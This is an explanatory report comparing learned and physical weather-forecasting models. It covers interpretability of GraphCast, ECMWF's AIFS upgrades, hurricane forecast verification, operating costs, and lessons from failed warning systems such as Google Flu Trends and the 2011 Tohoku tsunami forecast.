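AIFS produces the next state in one calculation, with no separate term for radiation or turbulence. The same weights contribute to temperature, wind and rain across the globe, so an investigator who finds a suspicious weight can't tell which physical process it represents. In *What is a realistic forecast?*, Ben-Bouallègue (2026) writes that a machine can read a network's learned rules but a person can't read them directly. He adds that developers of physical models also tune some of their rules to data, so the two kinds of model differ in degree.

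Training rewards a network for output close to past weather, so a wrong forecast can still look like real weather. Ben-Bouallègue describes one type of error, called a hallucination, as a feature that is statistically plausible but obviously wrong to someone who understands the phenomenon. The usual scores rarely reveal hallucinations, so people have to find them by examining individual forecasts.

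Physical models produce convincing mistakes too. The IFS sometimes forecasts squall lines, long bands of violent showers, that never form. ECMWF's *Extreme convection effects* traces these errors to the convection scheme, which cools the air near the ground. The cold air spreads and lifts the air at its edge, and the lifting triggers the scheme again. Because the cause is known, the guide can recommend that forecasters compare the forecast line with satellite and radar images, and be especially suspicious if the rainfall matches or exceeds the most extreme daily total in the model's own climate.

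An obvious way to check a learned forecast is to see whether its variables are consistent with each other. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* includes cases of rain without cloud. But an inconsistency doesn't always mean the forecast is bad. AIFS was trained on near-ground temperatures that came from a separate analysis and sometimes don't match the temperatures in the air above. In those situations, AIFS often forecasts temperature much better than the IFS does.

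### Rerunning the model and following its gradients

Speed is one large advantage of learned models for an investigator. At AIFS's usual speed, a two-day forecast should take about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. A centre with 100 such processors could make a thousand of these forecasts in five minutes, each from a slightly different starting state, and see which changes matter.

The investigator can also use gradients to calculate the effect of every input at once. Each gradient measures how much a chosen forecast quantity, such as tomorrow's rain in one valley, changes in response to a small change in one number in the starting state, such as the humidity over a patch of sea. Software for neural networks computes all these gradients in one backward pass through the calculation. To do the same with a physical model, developers have to write an adjoint, a companion program that works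 backwards through the equations. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) notes that this can take a lot of time and effort. ECMWF maintains an adjoint for its data assimilation, but a small service may have none.

Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models*, applied both gradients and relaxation to their own learned model, which has a 3-degree grid. Replacing the model's stratosphere or near-surface air with the true state considerably improved mid-latitude forecasts several days ahead, but correcting the tropics made almost no difference. The gradients identified much the same regions. This agreement shows that the two methods work together on a neural network, but it doesn't prove that the real tropics matter so little, because both methods describe how this one coarse model behaves.

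In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured how far a network's gradients can be from the physical ones. They simulated a fluid heated from below and trained four networks of different designs on the results. All four forecast the fluid well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. They then calculated how the temperature in a small area depended on the state 20 steps earlier, and compared each network's map of gradients with the map from the simulation's adjoint.

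On Chen and colleagues' measure of error, a blank map of zeros would score 1. The best network scored about 0.6 and the others between 1.4 and 2, so three of the four maps were further from the truth than a blank one. The network with the second-best forecasts had a map about as bad as that of the network with the worst forecasts. The researchers also made small changes to the starting state and confirmed that the gradients correctly predicted each network's own response, so the errors in those three maps came from how the networks modelled the fluid, not from the gradient calculation.

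Results from actual weather models are more encouraging. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows sensitivities from a learned weather model that closely resemble those of a physical adjoint, though they are smoother. It also cites work by Vonich and Hakim, who used GraphCast's gradients to correct its starting states and reduced the error of ten-day forecasts by 86%. A change to the starting state can also compensate for a flaw in the network, so the original analysis was not necessarily responsible for all of that 86%. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) tries to separate the two sources of error. Following gradients through a long forecast takes so much memory that this study used a version of GraphCast with a coarser, 1-degree grid. The corrections also depend on knowing how the weather turned out, so, like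 relaxation, they can only be made after the event.

### Searching inside GraphCast

Gradient methods treat the network as one long calculation, while interpretability research tries to find out what the intermediate numbers represent. Interpretability methods come from work on language models, and according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026), researchers have not yet applied them extensively to weather.

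Most of the studies so far concern GraphCast, which holds 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe and updates them in 16 layers. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, first tested whether any single number indicated a tropical cyclone. The best one scored 0.01 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, which is hardly better than guessing. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the 512 numbers as a combination of at most 32 patterns, called features, from a set of 4,096. One feature scored 0.48 and followed individual storms in every major ocean basin. Others tracked the extent of sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs. Strengthening or weakening the cyclone feature during a forecast made the predicted hurricane correspondingly stronger or weaker.

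This is progress, but a feature is not equivalent to a convection scheme. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained the autoencoder five times from different random starts. Each time, the position, strength and pressure pattern of cyclones were spread over several features, but the features changed from one training to the next. Two investigators examining the same bad forecast could therefore identify different sets of features.

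*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) found that some important features have no recognisable meaning. One of them is active at the same points of GraphCast's internal grid whatever the weather. Removing it increased the global error in two-day forecasts of the height of a mid-level pressure surface by 19%. A search limited to features with meteorological labels would have missed it.

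Gu and Last also tried to repair a known fault, GraphCast's tendency to make rapidly strengthening cyclones too weak. In seven such storms, they amplified a feature associated with convection and reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%. But they had chosen the best amount of amplification for each storm after seeing the outcome. When they chose the amount for each storm using only the other six, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the original forecast. Amplifying a feature associated with rotating winds reduced the error to 2.5 hPa, but simply adding the average error of the other storms reduced it to 2.3 hPa. The features clearly influence the forecast storm, since suppressing them weakened it far more than suppressing unrelated features did. But they may not have caused the original error, because amplifying one part of a network can compensate for a fault in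 another.

### What the lists of known issues contain

ECMWF publishes lists of known faults for both its physical and learned models. Its late-2015 list for the IFS, the physical model, has 25 entries, most of which name a specific cause. Forecast nights near coasts were too cold because the radiation calculation used a coarser grid than the rest of the model and blended land with sea. The model produced false cloudbursts of well over 100 mm at a few mountain grid points because of a weakness in the method that moves air between grid points. Tahiti was missing from the model's map of land and sea because the source data had errors.

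The entries for AIFS Single explain its general tendencies. Its forecasts are too smooth because training minimised squared error, and it misses small-scale extremes because its grid is about 28 km. A forecaster can't tell from these causes whether today's forecast is too low, or by how much. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* describes false pressure and temperature patterns that appear beneath high ground, such as the Andes, after about ten days, and slight rain in deserts where none should fall. For both faults, it reports only that investigations are under way.

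In one case, ECMWF did find the cause of a fault in AIFS. The model kept forecasting rain at the same isolated grid points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, even under clear skies. The amount was usually a millimetre or two a day but sometimes 25 mm. ECMWF found that the network had learned a false link between soil moisture and rain because the training gave soil moisture too much weight. The spots disappeared after the developers cut that weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the model. This causal explanation is as good as any in the IFS list, though it concerns the training rather than a step in the forecast.

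The repair was also quick, and the new version came into use in July 2025, five months after AIFS became operational. By contrast, the 2015 list already explained that showers in the IFS stopped at the coast because the model dropped their rain at once, so they could not drift inland. ECMWF changed this only in May 2026. A learned model can therefore be faster to fix than a physical model whose fault is already understood. But retraining can alter the whole model. ECMWF describes the new AIFS as having "equivalent (but not identical) skill and bias", so a centre has to check it everywhere, not just in the Fens.

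### An illustrative afternoon

The next table gives rough times for investigating a global forecast. They assume that the centre has the staff, computers and software ready.

| Step | Physical model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Check the record and known issues | Minutes | Minutes |
| Repeat the forecast | An hour or more | Minutes |
| Separate the processes | Minutes, if the run saved them | No direct equivalent |
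| Change one component | Hours for a rerun | Days, if it means retraining |
| Find the most influential inputs | Hours, with an adjoint | Minutes |
| Pull a region towards the true weather | Only after the event | Only after the event |

Suppose a flood service must decide by 18:00 on Tuesday whether to evacuate a campsite in a mountain valley, which floods after about 100 mm of rain. At noon, the learned model predicts 40 mm by Wednesday morning and the physical model predicts 140 mm.

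By 12:15 the forecaster has confirmed from the records that both models are the current versions and started from the same complete analysis. The models' known issues support opposite conclusions about which forecast is wrong, because the learned model tends to miss local extremes and the physical model sometimes predicts squall lines that don't form.

Rerunning the learned model gives 40 mm again, so the file was not damaged. The model's gradients show that the forecast rain depends most on humidity over the sea to the south-west, where an extra gram of water vapour per kilogram of air would add 8 mm. If that rate held, closing the 100 mm gap would take 12.5 extra grams, far more than any likely error in the analysis. A thousand reruns from slightly different starting states give between 25 and 60 mm. By 13:00 the forecaster knows that the forecast is stable, but it would also be stable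 if the model always underestimated mountain storms.

The physical model's saved output is more informative. Its convection scheme accounts for 90 of the 140 mm and keeps triggering along the same ridge. That could be the known fault or a real storm held in place by the mountains. The forecaster starts a regional rerun with a different convection setting and meanwhile watches the radar for a band of rain off the coast.

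The band appears on radar at 15:00, close to where the physical model put it and much heavier than in the learned forecast. An hour later the rerun finishes with 110 mm, so the forecast flood does not depend on the original convection setting. The forecaster orders the evacuation at 16:15, without knowing why the learned model is so low. The breakdown by process showed which observation to look for, though it did not prove the physical model right. If the radar had stayed clear, the breakdown would have been a good reason to distrust the physical model's 140 mm.

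## What forecasting centres have learned from running both kinds of model

The forecaster in the campsite example could compare two forecasts because the service ran both models every day. The large forecasting centres have done this only since 2025. Since then, an upgrade has improved ECMWF's physical model but made its learned model worse, and a hurricane has struck Florida a day earlier and much farther east than the main physical models had predicted.

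### What the main centres run

On 25 February 2025, ECMWF put AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time, into operation alongside the IFS. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over leading physical models on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, although AIFS has a much coarser grid than the IFS. The learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July 2025, according to slides by ECMWF (2025). On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the IFS and both versions of AIFS at the same time.

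The new AIFS also forecasts ocean waves and snow cover. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports errors in wave height about 10% smaller than those of the new IFS. A learned model can replace a physical one only for the quantities it forecasts, so each added variable makes AIFS more useful as a backup. Europe's Copernicus flood service now also uses AIFS Single. It plots the river forecast based on AIFS as a line over the range from the physical ensemble, so a flood forecaster can see at once whether the two disagree (Sleigh 2026, *ECMWF Updates*).

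NOAA introduced three systems in December 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) makes a single learned forecast, and AIGEFS is a learned ensemble of 31 members. HGEFS pools these members with NOAA's physical ensemble for a total of 62. According to NOAA's release in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), AIGEFS extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with the physical ensemble. In early tests, the pooled ensemble consistently did better than either the learned or the physical ensemble alone.

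The gain from pooling is encouraging for keeping a physical model, because physical members that only added errors should have made the forecast worse when pooled with the better-performing learned members. But the pooled ensemble also has twice as many members, and a larger ensemble usually gives better probabilities. Comparing it with an ensemble of 62 learned members would show how much of the gain comes from the physics.

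### Steering a physical model with a learned forecast

In May 2026, Canada's weather service made its main global system a hybrid in which a learned model called GEML, based on GraphCast, guides a physical model. The service does not use GEML alone because GEML forecasts too few variables for daily operations and smooths out fine detail that matters in some kinds of extreme weather (Environment and Climate Change Canada, 2026).

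The method is called spectral nudging. At each step, the program separates the broad patterns in the physical forecast, such as large highs and lows, from the smaller features. It then pulls the broad patterns part of the way towards the learned forecast:

nudged pattern = physical pattern + (learned pattern − physical pattern) × time step / adjustment time

Suppose the adjustment time is 12 hours and the physical model's broad temperature pattern is 3 °C warmer than GEML's over Hudson Bay. In one hour, nudging cools the physical model's pattern by a twelfth of the difference, or 0.25 °C. The physical equations also keep changing the forecast, so it moves towards GEML's without copying it. According to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Global Environmental eMuLator*, the system nudges only large-scale temperature and horizontal wind. The physical model still calculates clouds, rain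 and small storms.

When Environment and Climate Change Canada released an experimental version of the hybrid, it estimated that forecasts seven days ahead gained about half a day of predictability. Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Data-Driven Weather Forecasting for Improving Numerical Weather Prediction Skill*, found that nudging also improved forecasts of tropical cyclones' tracks without worsening forecasts of their strength. Before the switch, the Canadian service tested the hybrid for more than a year and compared its forecasts with those of the existing system.

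The hybrid is a better failsafe against a GEML crash than against an unnoticed error in GEML's forecast. If GEML stops running, the centre can set the nudging to zero and still have a complete physical forecast. If GEML runs but puts a large storm in the wrong place, the nudging pulls the physical forecast towards the same mistake. The WP-MIP comparison found that the Canadian hybrid inherited its cold bias in this way. The centre could get some warning by recording the size of the nudging corrections, since a large correction means that the two models disagree. A separate run without nudging would show the disagreement more clearly, but it would require running another physical forecast.

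### A better analysis that made AIFS worse

The May 2026 upgrade of the IFS, Cycle 50r1, changed the analysis as well as the forecast model. The changes include a new ocean and sea-ice model, snow on top of the sea ice, and more exchange of information between atmosphere and ocean during data assimilation (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026, *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*). In ECMWF's tests, the new analysis was more accurate and IFS forecasts improved.

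Before the upgrade, ECMWF also tested how the new analysis would affect learned models. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) started five of them from a pre-operational version of the analysis between 21 January and 20 March 2026, and compared their errors with those of the same models started from the old analysis. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did about as well with either analysis, but GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS did worse with the new one. According to Clare and colleagues, the first version of AIFS had errors in near-ground temperature up to 20% larger when it started from the new analysis.

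The three models that got worse were all fine-tuned, which means they had a last phase of training on recent data. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet were not. Fine-tuning on ECMWF's operational analyses improves forecasts because it fits the network to the data it will start from each day, but it also fits the network to the systematic errors in those analyses.

Correcting an error in the analysis can make a network's forecasts worse. Suppose the old analysis always made the air over Arctic sea ice 2 °C too warm, so that an ordinary winter day of −20 °C appeared as −18 °C. A network trained on this record would associate −20 °C with unusually cold air and the winds and pressures that normally accompany it. When a better analysis correctly gives −20 °C on an ordinary day, the network forecasts the weather that followed cold spells in its training record. A physical model would not make this error,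 because it calculates what air at −20 °C will do.

The damage also varied by region. The models' average temperature error over the northern hemisphere hardly changed, but GraphCast's six-day forecasts had become colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, perhaps because of the new treatment of sea ice. A centre that checked only the hemispheric average could have missed this.

### How ECMWF retrained it

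To adapt AIFS to the new analysis, ECMWF had only about five months of examples, from mid-May to September 2024 and in December 2024. Chantry and colleagues first added a final round of training on the new data alone. Depending on how quickly they let the weights change, the network either fitted those few months too closely or failed to learn the new analysis. Mixing the new data with several years of older operational analyses worked better, and ECMWF used that method for version 2.

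The retraining was short. According to ECMWF (2026), the ensemble version was trained for 300,000 steps on ERA5, as before, and then for only 7,900 on the mixture of analyses. The data were harder to obtain, because each extra month of examples required running the new physical system over that month.

Version 2 did better than version 1 when both started from the new analysis, but its errors in near-ground Arctic temperature were still up to 30% larger than version 1's had been with the old analysis. Part of this increase may come from the scoring, because Chantry and colleagues checked each version against the analysis it started from, and the two analyses differ most over sea ice. When checked against observations, the learned ensemble still generally forecast Arctic temperatures better than the new IFS did. Clare and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem comes from a lack of winter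 examples, since December was the only Arctic winter month in the new data.

ECMWF also accepted slightly larger average errors in AIFS Single version 2 to reduce smoothing. Chantry and colleagues consider its forecasts more useful, even though they are less skilful on the usual scores.

### Why both systems changed on the same day

ECMWF switched from version 1 to version 2 of AIFS ENS between the midnight and 06 UTC forecasts on 12 May 2026, when it also upgraded the IFS. It told users that the two systems had to change together because version 1 did worse when it started from the new IFS analysis. To upgrade the IFS alone without harming AIFS, ECMWF would have had to keep the old assimilation system running just to supply AIFS.

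Upgrading both systems at once makes it harder for a centre to use each to check the other. New faults tend to appear in new versions, as in June 2019, when a changed vegetation type caused the impossible cold patches in the IFS. An unchanged second model would then be a useful reference, but after 12 May ECMWF had no forecasting system of its own with a long record in its current form. Testing beforehand partly made up for this. Users could examine the new IFS's test forecasts from 19 February, nearly twelve weeks before the switch. For AIFS ENS, ECMWF advised them to use only test data from 14 April onwards, four weeks before the switch.

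On the same day, ECMWF stopped running the outside learned models, including Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, which the new analysis had not harmed. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues explain that these models were out of date, that some did not forecast rain, and that national centres now provide newer ones, including Germany's AICON, Canada's GEML and NOAA's AIGFS and AIGEFS. These newer models are less varied than the number of countries suggests, because GEML and the NOAA models all descend from GraphCast. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan point out that the "vast majority" of learned systems depend on ERA5 and the IFS analysis. GEML depends on them somewhat less, because its developers, according to Separovic, fine-tuned it on ECMWF analyses and then on five years of Canadian ones. An ECMWF upgrade should therefore disturb GEML less, though a Canadian upgrade might disturb it more.

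In this episode the input improved and only the learned model's forecasts got worse, whereas in the usual common-cause failure one bad input misleads both models. A comparison with the IFS could have exposed the fault even if nobody had tested for it, so the physical model is a safeguard against this kind of failure. AIFS protects less well against faults in the physical system, because it depends on that system for its starting state.

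The problem will probably return. Sleigh tells users that an upgrade of the IFS will very probably require an upgrade of AIFS too. A centre that wanted a learned model for emergencies, when it might have to borrow another centre's analysis, could have a reason to prefer one without fine-tuning. Such a model would be less accurate on ordinary days but less sensitive to differences in its starting data.

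### Forecasting directly from observations

AI-DOP, ECMWF's prototype that forecasts directly from observations, never uses an analysis, so it would not need retraining when the analysis changes. The reasons Sleigh's presentation gives for this research include removing all "hard inter-dependencies" between the physical and learned systems and making ECMWF less vulnerable to changes in the supercomputer market. The prototype already runs in real time, and the presentation shows its temperature forecast for 8 April beside those of the IFS and AIFS. AI-DOP can forecast winds where it has no direct wind measurements, which suggests it has learned how different kinds of observation relate to one another.

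Such a model would remove the most obvious fault that the two systems share. In the earlier reliability example, a bad analysis caused nearly all the cases in which both models missed a storm, so a model that bypassed the analysis could prevent most of those shared misses. The two systems would still use the same observations, and some storms would still be hard for both to forecast.

A network that takes in raw measurements, such as AI-DOP, would probably need retraining when satellites fail or new ones carry instruments that did not exist during training, as AIFS did when its analysis changed. But the IFS and AI-DOP would not have to change on the same day. ECMWF describes standalone learned systems as "not yet operationally proven", and nobody has shown that AI-DOP could replace the IFS in a severe storm.

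### Hurricane forecasts in 2025

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. After the season, it scores its own forecasts and the models' forecasts against its best reconstruction of each storm. The 2025 season was the first in which its forecasters used learned models in real time. The most successful was Google DeepMind's, which averages the members of a learned ensemble.

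*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares all the forecasts on the same cases. The next table shows the forecasts' average errors, converted to kilometres for the position of the storm's centre and kilometres per hour for its strongest sustained wind.

| Forecast | Atlantic position, 3 days | Atlantic position, 5 days | Atlantic wind, 3 days | Eastern Pacific position, 5 days | Eastern Pacific wind, 3 days |
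|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official | 151 | 312 | 27 | 207 | 19 |
| Google DeepMind (learned) | 123 | 321 | 27 | 162 | 24 |
| HCCA (blend of models) | 162 | 301 | 33 | 225 | 21 |
| ECMWF physical model | 190 | 323 | 55 | 252 | 38 |
| US global physical model (GFS) | 238 | 671 | 48 | 295 | 32 |
| US hurricane model HAFS-A (physical) | 198 | 334 | 30 | 302 | 26 |
| Simple statistical baseline | 544 | 794 | 57 | 748 | 36 |

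HCCA weights several models by their past performance and corrects their biases. The baseline forecast uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the history of earlier storms, and a model that is no more accurate than this has no skill.

A plan to keep a physical model as a backup needs to specify which one, because the physical models differed greatly in accuracy. For Atlantic storms five days ahead, ECMWF's physical model was almost as accurate as DeepMind's AI model, while the GFS, another physical model, had errors twice as large.

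A model that is a good backup for forecasting a hurricane's track may be a poor one for forecasting its strength, because the models ranked differently on wind. ECMWF's physical model barely beat the baseline in the Atlantic and did worse than it in the eastern Pacific. The hurricane model HAFS-A, which covers a limited region in finer detail, came close to DeepMind's model at three days. It was the most accurate at five days in the eastern Pacific, with an average error of 22 km/h, compared with 31 km/h for DeepMind's model and 26 km/h for the official forecast.

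ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, also forecast tracks well in 2025 but was worse than the baseline on intensity, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). It made storms much too weak. A forecaster who checked its intensity forecasts against ECMWF's physical model would have been comparing two systems with almost no skill at that task. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a post-processing step that reduced AIFS's intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms. The correction so far applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

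The official forecast is not independent of the models in these comparisons, because forecasters see the models' output before they write it. In the Atlantic, the official forecast beat the blends at most lead times, and its five-day position error was slightly smaller than DeepMind's. Hurricane Melissa, one of the season's three Category 5 storms, struck Jamaica in October 2025. NOAA reports that the official forecast four days before landfall was only about 20 km off. The official forecast's average five-day error for that storm was about half the usual size, and DeepMind's model did as well or slightly better.

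Forecasts from physical models also arrive late. The GFS run that starts from noon UTC is not ready until about 16 UTC, an hour after the official noon forecast goes out. The forecasters therefore use the run from 06 UTC and shift it to match the storm's position at noon. The figures in the table include this delay.

One season is a small sample. The five-day comparison covers 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them successive forecasts for the same storm. It also leaves out the first storms of the season, which occurred before DeepMind's model was available.

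### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

Preliminary figures for 2026 from James Franklin, a former branch chief at NHC, cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together up to 6 September. DeepMind's position errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. Its wind forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate. These results come mostly from the Pacific. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had ten named storms all year and only one hurricane, in October. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, ten of them hurricanes (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*).

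Average errors do not measure how consistent a model's successive forecasts are. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the western islands of Hawaii in early September, DeepMind had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped back and forth before settling on a path farther east. The official forecast moved east steadily, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. An emergency manager deciding on an evacuation may prefer a slightly less accurate forecast that does not change direction every six hours.

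The Atlantic's one hurricane, Isaias, made landfall at Destin, Florida, on 9 October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by HurriLab, a company founded by a former top science officer at NHC. The physical ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA favoured a weaker, slower storm making landfall farther west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi. They put the landfall at least 24 hours too late, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average. The learned ensembles from both centres did much better. DeepMind's ensemble did best, predicting the landfall time to within a few hours three days ahead.

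In this case, the physical models gave the worst forecasts. A service with a rule to trust the physical model in any disagreement would have prepared the wrong stretch of coast and expected the storm a day later than it arrived. The two physical ensembles also agreed, so a forecaster who looked only at them would have been too confident. NOAA's pooled ensemble might not have corrected the error either, because an average of its learned and physical members would probably have put the landfall west of Destin.

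But NHC's blended forecast was better than DeepMind's at predicting the storm's strength, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Forecasters also could not explain why the learned models favoured the eastern track. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that relying on such a model is a little uncomfortable because "we like to know why" an answer is right. Before landfall, the best reason to trust DeepMind's forecast was its record in the 2025 season and earlier in 2026.

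### What it costs to run both

Once trained, a learned model needs much less energy, time and computing power to make a forecast than a physical model does. ECMWF says an AIFS forecast takes about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional one, and according to slides by Rouil it runs in two minutes instead of an hour. NOAA's learned model for single forecasts, AIGFS, uses up to 99.7% less computing power than its physical counterpart, according to CDO Magazine (2026). NOAA's learned ensemble needs 9% of the computing power of the physical one, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

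The thousandfold saving is partly because AIFS forecasts in less detail. The IFS has about ten times as many grid points at each level of the atmosphere, and 137 levels where the first AIFS had 13. It therefore calculates roughly a hundred times as many values for each variable, and does so for every few minutes of the forecast instead of every six hours.

Adding a learned ensemble is an easy decision for a centre that already has a physical one, because it needs little extra computing. At NOAA's ratio, if the physical ensemble uses 100 units of computing, running both uses 109. Keeping the physical ensemble after the learned one has become better takes much more computing, since dropping it would seem to save 100 of the 109 units, or 92%.

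The real saving would be much smaller, because the learned model still needs an analysis to start from. Suppose data assimilation uses another 100 units. The total is then 209, and dropping the physical ensemble saves a little under half. The centre would also have to maintain the physical model, since data assimilation uses it to produce the first guess. So as long as learned models start from a physical analysis, keeping the physical forecasts mainly takes extra computer time, since most of the development work is needed anyway. If models such as AI-DOP replaced the analysis, the centre would be running and maintaining the whole physical system only as a backup.

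Physical systems need more computing power as centres ask more of them. Sleigh's presentation describes a plan to double the resolution of part of ECMWF's data assimilation as "extremely computationally demanding" and hard to finish in time for the forecast. Fortier (2025), in a presentation on Canada's forecasting computers, wrote: "We can't continue throwing CPUs at this problem." Learned models could reduce the demand for computing, but centres may then be tempted to cut the physical ensemble's size or resolution. A backup with fewer members or a coarser grid would not have the track record the centre had relied on.

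Running two systems also takes more staff time than running one, which the computing figures don't include. Each upgrade of the IFS now means retraining and testing AIFS as well, and forecasters have to learn two sets of known faults.

### What stopped when NOAA retired an old model

Closing an old model can cause problems for people who never look at its forecasts directly. NOAA switched off the North American Mesoscale model (NAM) at 12 UTC on 3 November 2026. Its replacement, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, is also a physical model. Its advantages include hourly updates and a 3 km grid across North America, which NOAA (2026) considers fine enough to predict thunderstorms and flash floods.

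Yet pilots lost a product they had used for decades. AIN's *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3* (2026) explains that the National Weather Service had used NAM data to produce its coded text tables of winds and temperatures at flight altitudes. The tables for the mainland United States, Alaska and Hawaii ended when NAM did. The agency directed pilots to a graphical product with finer detail and hourly updates. The forecast information is still available and probably better, but any dispatcher or program that read the old tables had to change.

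The same notice discontinued several other systems, including NAM Model Output Statistics, which post-processed NAM's forecasts and could not simply be carried over to NAM's replacement.

All this happened during a planned change from one physical model to another, announced in advance. An unplanned switch to a learned model could interrupt more products, because learned models forecast fewer variables, often at longer intervals. AIFS, for example, produces output every six hours, which is not often enough for a product that needs hourly wind. A centre that relies on one model as the fallback for another therefore has to identify which tables, corrections and warning programs use each model's output, and check that they still work with output from the other.

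## Warning systems that failed, and what caught the failure

Weather services have run learned models beside physical ones only since 2025, too short a time for many public inquiries into missed warnings. Warning systems for influenza, tsunamis, missiles and earthquakes have longer records, and several operators have published accounts of their failures. Of the systems in this section, only Google Flu Trends was clearly a learned model. The others also used computers to turn measurements into warnings, but most followed rules written by people. Their failures are still relevant because a wrong output has to be caught while there is time to act, whether or not it came from a learned model.

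### Flu estimates that stayed too high for two years

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. Its developers fitted it to figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. These figures usually come out about two weeks late, so a good estimate from searches would have given health officials earlier warning.

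By February 2013, Google Flu Trends was predicting more than double the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported, according to *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 paper on the failure. The system's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

To build Google Flu Trends, developers looked for the best matches among 50 million search terms, but they had only 1,152 data points to match them to. With so many candidates, some terms fit by accident. The developers threw out searches about high school basketball, for example, which follow the flu only because both peak in winter. The first version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. Changes to Google's search engine probably caused later errors. When the engine began suggesting searches for flu treatments, more people made those searches, whether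 or not more people were ill. AIFS had a similar problem when ECMWF improved its analysis, because both systems were still using rules fitted to the old input.

The CDC figures were a good second source because they came from patients rather than searches, and their two-week delay hardly mattered for catching an error that lasted two years. A simple projection from CDC figures that were already available had an average error 36% smaller than Google's, and a combination of the two had an error 52% smaller. New CDC figures arrived every week, but no routine used them to correct Google's estimates. One week's error was a good predictor of the next week's, so regular recalibration could have removed much of it.

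### A tsunami forecast for the wrong earthquake

On 11 March 2011 an established physical method gave the wrong answer. Only the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) issues tsunami warnings to the Japanese public. *First Results of the 2011 Off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (2011) describes the agency's database of more than 100,000 simulated tsunamis. After an earthquake, the agency estimates the location and magnitude, looks up the closest simulation, and issues a warning about three minutes after the shaking starts. The warning has to be this fast because a tsunami can reach the Japanese coast within minutes.

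The earthquake struck at 14:46. The Japan Meteorological Agency first put its magnitude at 7.9, but the final figure was 9.0, which means the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as the first estimate implied. The agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) gives the forecast tsunami heights for the three worst-hit prefectures.

| Time of forecast | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima | Based on |
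|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:50 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m | Magnitude 7.9 |
| 15:14 | Over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m | A buoy offshore |
| 15:31 | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Buoys and coastal gauges |

Gauges measured tsunami heights of at least 8.5 m at Miyako in Iwate and at least 9.3 m at Soma in Fukushima before the waves damaged them or cut off their data.

The quick estimate of magnitude uses seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. A magnitude 9 earthquake produces much stronger slow waves than a magnitude 8, but its fast waves are about the same size. The estimate therefore levels off near magnitude 8, just as the river-forecasting networks could not forecast a flow above a certain ceiling. As a result, the agency looked up tsunami simulations for too small an earthquake, which would have been a problem however good the simulations were.

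The agency had no obvious reason to doubt the first calculation's magnitude of 7.9, because research had led it to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that region. A second calculation uses slow waves and takes about 15 minutes, but the shaking had driven most of the necessary seismometers in Japan off their scales. Both calculations depended on seismometers and failed because the earthquake was so large, a common-cause failure in the situation for which the second calculation existed. The agency obtained a magnitude of 8.8 from stations around the world about 50 minutes after the earthquake.

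At about 15:10, a GPS buoy 10 km off the coast of Iwate recorded a rapid rise in sea level, and four minutes later the agency used this reading to raise its forecast. The buoy measured the wave directly, so an error in the estimated earthquake magnitude could not affect its reading. Pressure gauges on the sea bed farther offshore might have allowed an earlier correction, but the agency had no established procedure for using their data to update a warning.

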